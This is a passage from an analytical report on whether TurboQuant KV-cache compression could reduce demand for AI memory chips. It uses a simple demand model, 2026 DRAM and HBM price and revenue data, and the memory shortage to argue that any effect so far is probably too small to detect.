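The saving depends on what operators were using before. A Seoul Economic Daily headline of 27 March, cited by Ben-Basat and colleagues, put TurboQuant's "actual effect" at 2.6 times. This is probably the gain over methods already in use, since going from an 8-bit cache to 3 bits saves a factor of 2.67, or 2.56 if the stored vector lengths are included. *The Demand Destroyer*, by thesynthesisai, describes the same figure as the saving "in practice", compared with sixfold "in the lab". That wording suggests a measurement on real servers, but the two figures may differ only because they use different baselines.

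A simple model shows what such savings could do to demand. Let $s$ be the cache's share of all AI memory and $c$ the compression beyond what operators already use. If people use AI as much as before, memory demand falls by

$$s\left(1-\frac1c\right)$$

and total use must grow by the following factor to make up for it:

$$g=\frac{1}{1-s\left(1-\frac1c\right)}$$

The share $s$ varies a great deal. A single request with 128,000 tokens needs about 43 GB of cache on Llama 3.1 70B, according to DIGITIMES's *KV Cache成長未等比例轉化CXL需求 Host DRAM容量與重載時間決定AI導入邊界* (2026). The model's weights take up about 140 GB in BF16, so the cache accounts for 23% of the memory with one such request and 48% with three. Servers with many users can have higher shares, but the memory used for training holds no such cache. The table therefore uses 25% and 50%:

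| Extra compression, $c$ | Cache share, $s$ | Fall in demand at constant use | Growth needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 1.14 times |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1.33 times |
| 2.6 | 25% | 15% | 1.18 times |
| 2.6 | 50% | 31% | 1.44 times |
| 6 | 25% | 21% | 1.26 times |
| 6 | 50% | 42% | 1.71 times |

The rows with twofold compression are the most realistic for an operator that already uses FP8, because independent tests found small accuracy losses at 4 bits and much larger ones at 3. Even so, a 25% fall in demand would be serious for memory makers.

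Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that demand could still rise if use grew more than sixfold. In the model, much less growth would be enough if the number of users rises and operators add memory for both weights and caches. But if only contexts get longer, the weights take up no more space than before, and contexts would have to become six times as long to fill the space that sixfold compression frees.

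Growth on that scale is possible. Citing Nvidia's data, 卜 reports that the average number of tokens a model writes per question has grown more than fivefold a year since late 2024, to between 30,000 and 40,000. If caches grew that fast, they would offset a twofold saving in about five months and a sixfold one in about 13 months, though they may grow more slowly because they also hold prompts. But this growth began before TurboQuant existed, so it can offset a saving without being an example of the Jevons paradox.

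### Why a shortage can absorb the saving

Memory sales can also hold up because buyers may want more chips than factories can make. SK Hynix said in October that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. If demand is twice supply, a 42% fall, the largest in the table, would still leave demand 17% above supply. SK Hynix would sell just as many chips, though it might have to accept lower prices.

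The company has an interest in describing demand as strong, and buyers often order more than they need during a shortage, so the true gap may be smaller. But the shortage has led some buyers to change their products. SK Hynix said customers were switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones so they could build more AI chips from a limited supply. These customers put less memory in each product and still bought all they could get, much as Song had predicted for compression.

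Other industries are also short of memory. Servers account for 60% to 70% of memory demand, up from about 30% before the AI boom, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies quoted by Fortune (2026). If AI companies bought less, phone and PC makers could buy some of that memory instead, though probably at lower prices.

### Prices and sales by December 2026

Memory chip buyers reacted less to Google's post than investors in memory companies did. In the week to 27 March, an index of DRAM spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, fell 1.1%, according to Eugene. The price of a common type of DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, fell 4.4%.

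Prices then rose steeply. The table shows TrendForce's figures for contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. The figures for the second and third quarters come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), and the forecasts for 2027 from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026):

| Quarter | Rise in DRAM prices from the quarter before |
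|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | 10% to 15%, or 15% to 20% including HBM |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | 5% to 10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | 3% to 8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 (forecast) | 0% to 5% each |

The three price increases in 2026 make DRAM almost three times as expensive as in the first quarter. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. At those prices, the memory in a chip with 288 GB of HBM4 would cost about $6,900 to $12,700.

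Industry-wide DRAM revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter, to more than $192.6 billion, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). Prices rose 40%, so either manufacturers shipped less or many buyers' prices rose by less than reported. One possible reason is that long-term contracts with price caps cover almost half of purchases.

SK Hynix's quarterly revenue doubled from 52.6 trillion won at the start of the year to 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter. Its operating profit that quarter was 83.3 trillion won (SK hynix, 2026). The company expects the memory chip shortage to last through 2030, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). Samsung's second-quarter operating profit was 19 times that of a year earlier (Morningstar, *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback*).

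Cloud companies plan to spend even more. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68% of* (2026), TrendForce forecast that the largest ones would increase capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected memory's share to rise from 47% to 68%. These figures imply that spending on memory will more than double in 2027 while spending on everything else falls by about 9%. If the forecast is right, these companies have a strong reason to compress whatever they can.

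In November the International Energy Agency said shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were limiting the growth of data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

High prices also reflect limited supply. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) reported that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's view that shipments were still growing in the fourth quarter, unless Han's sources meant supply to customers outside AI.

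### The later falls in chip shares

Chip shares fell several times after March despite these results. In July, Samsung's shares lost 6.9% on the day the company announced its nineteenfold profit increase. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) attributed the wider decline to doubts that AI companies could keep spending so much.

A larger fall came in the autumn, when the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centers. These concerns are about how much AI companies will build, and would affect chip makers even without cache compression.

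### What can be learned from rising demand

Demand can grow even while compression is reducing it, and nobody knows how much memory operators would have bought without TurboQuant. The effect so far is probably too small to see. If caches took up half of AI memory, and operators used TurboQuant to halve the size of a tenth of them, demand for AI memory would be 2.5% lower. A change that small wouldn't be noticeable in a market where prices rose by 80% in one quarter.

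TurboQuant is also only one of many improvements in efficiency. In *More Performance From Every Byte*, written for Nvidia, Elmeleegy (2026) says that the company's newest chips have only about 3% more HBM than the previous generation but do up to 30 times as much work per dollar when running agents. Even if someone could show that greater efficiency increased demand for memory in 2026, improvements like these, rather than TurboQuant, might have caused most of the increase.

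Long-term contracts make the sales figures even less informative. SK Hynix has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 major customers, so its sales would fall slowly if those customers started to need fewer chips.

Operators' own records would be better evidence. They could show whether a company that switched from FP8 to a 4-bit cache later bought less memory than similar companies that didn't, and whether its customers used its models more. No operator appears to have published such a comparison. Operators with customers waiting can fill the freed memory at once, so the effect on chip purchases may be clearer if supply catches up with demand. Operators without waiting customers would then have to attract more use or buy fewer chips.
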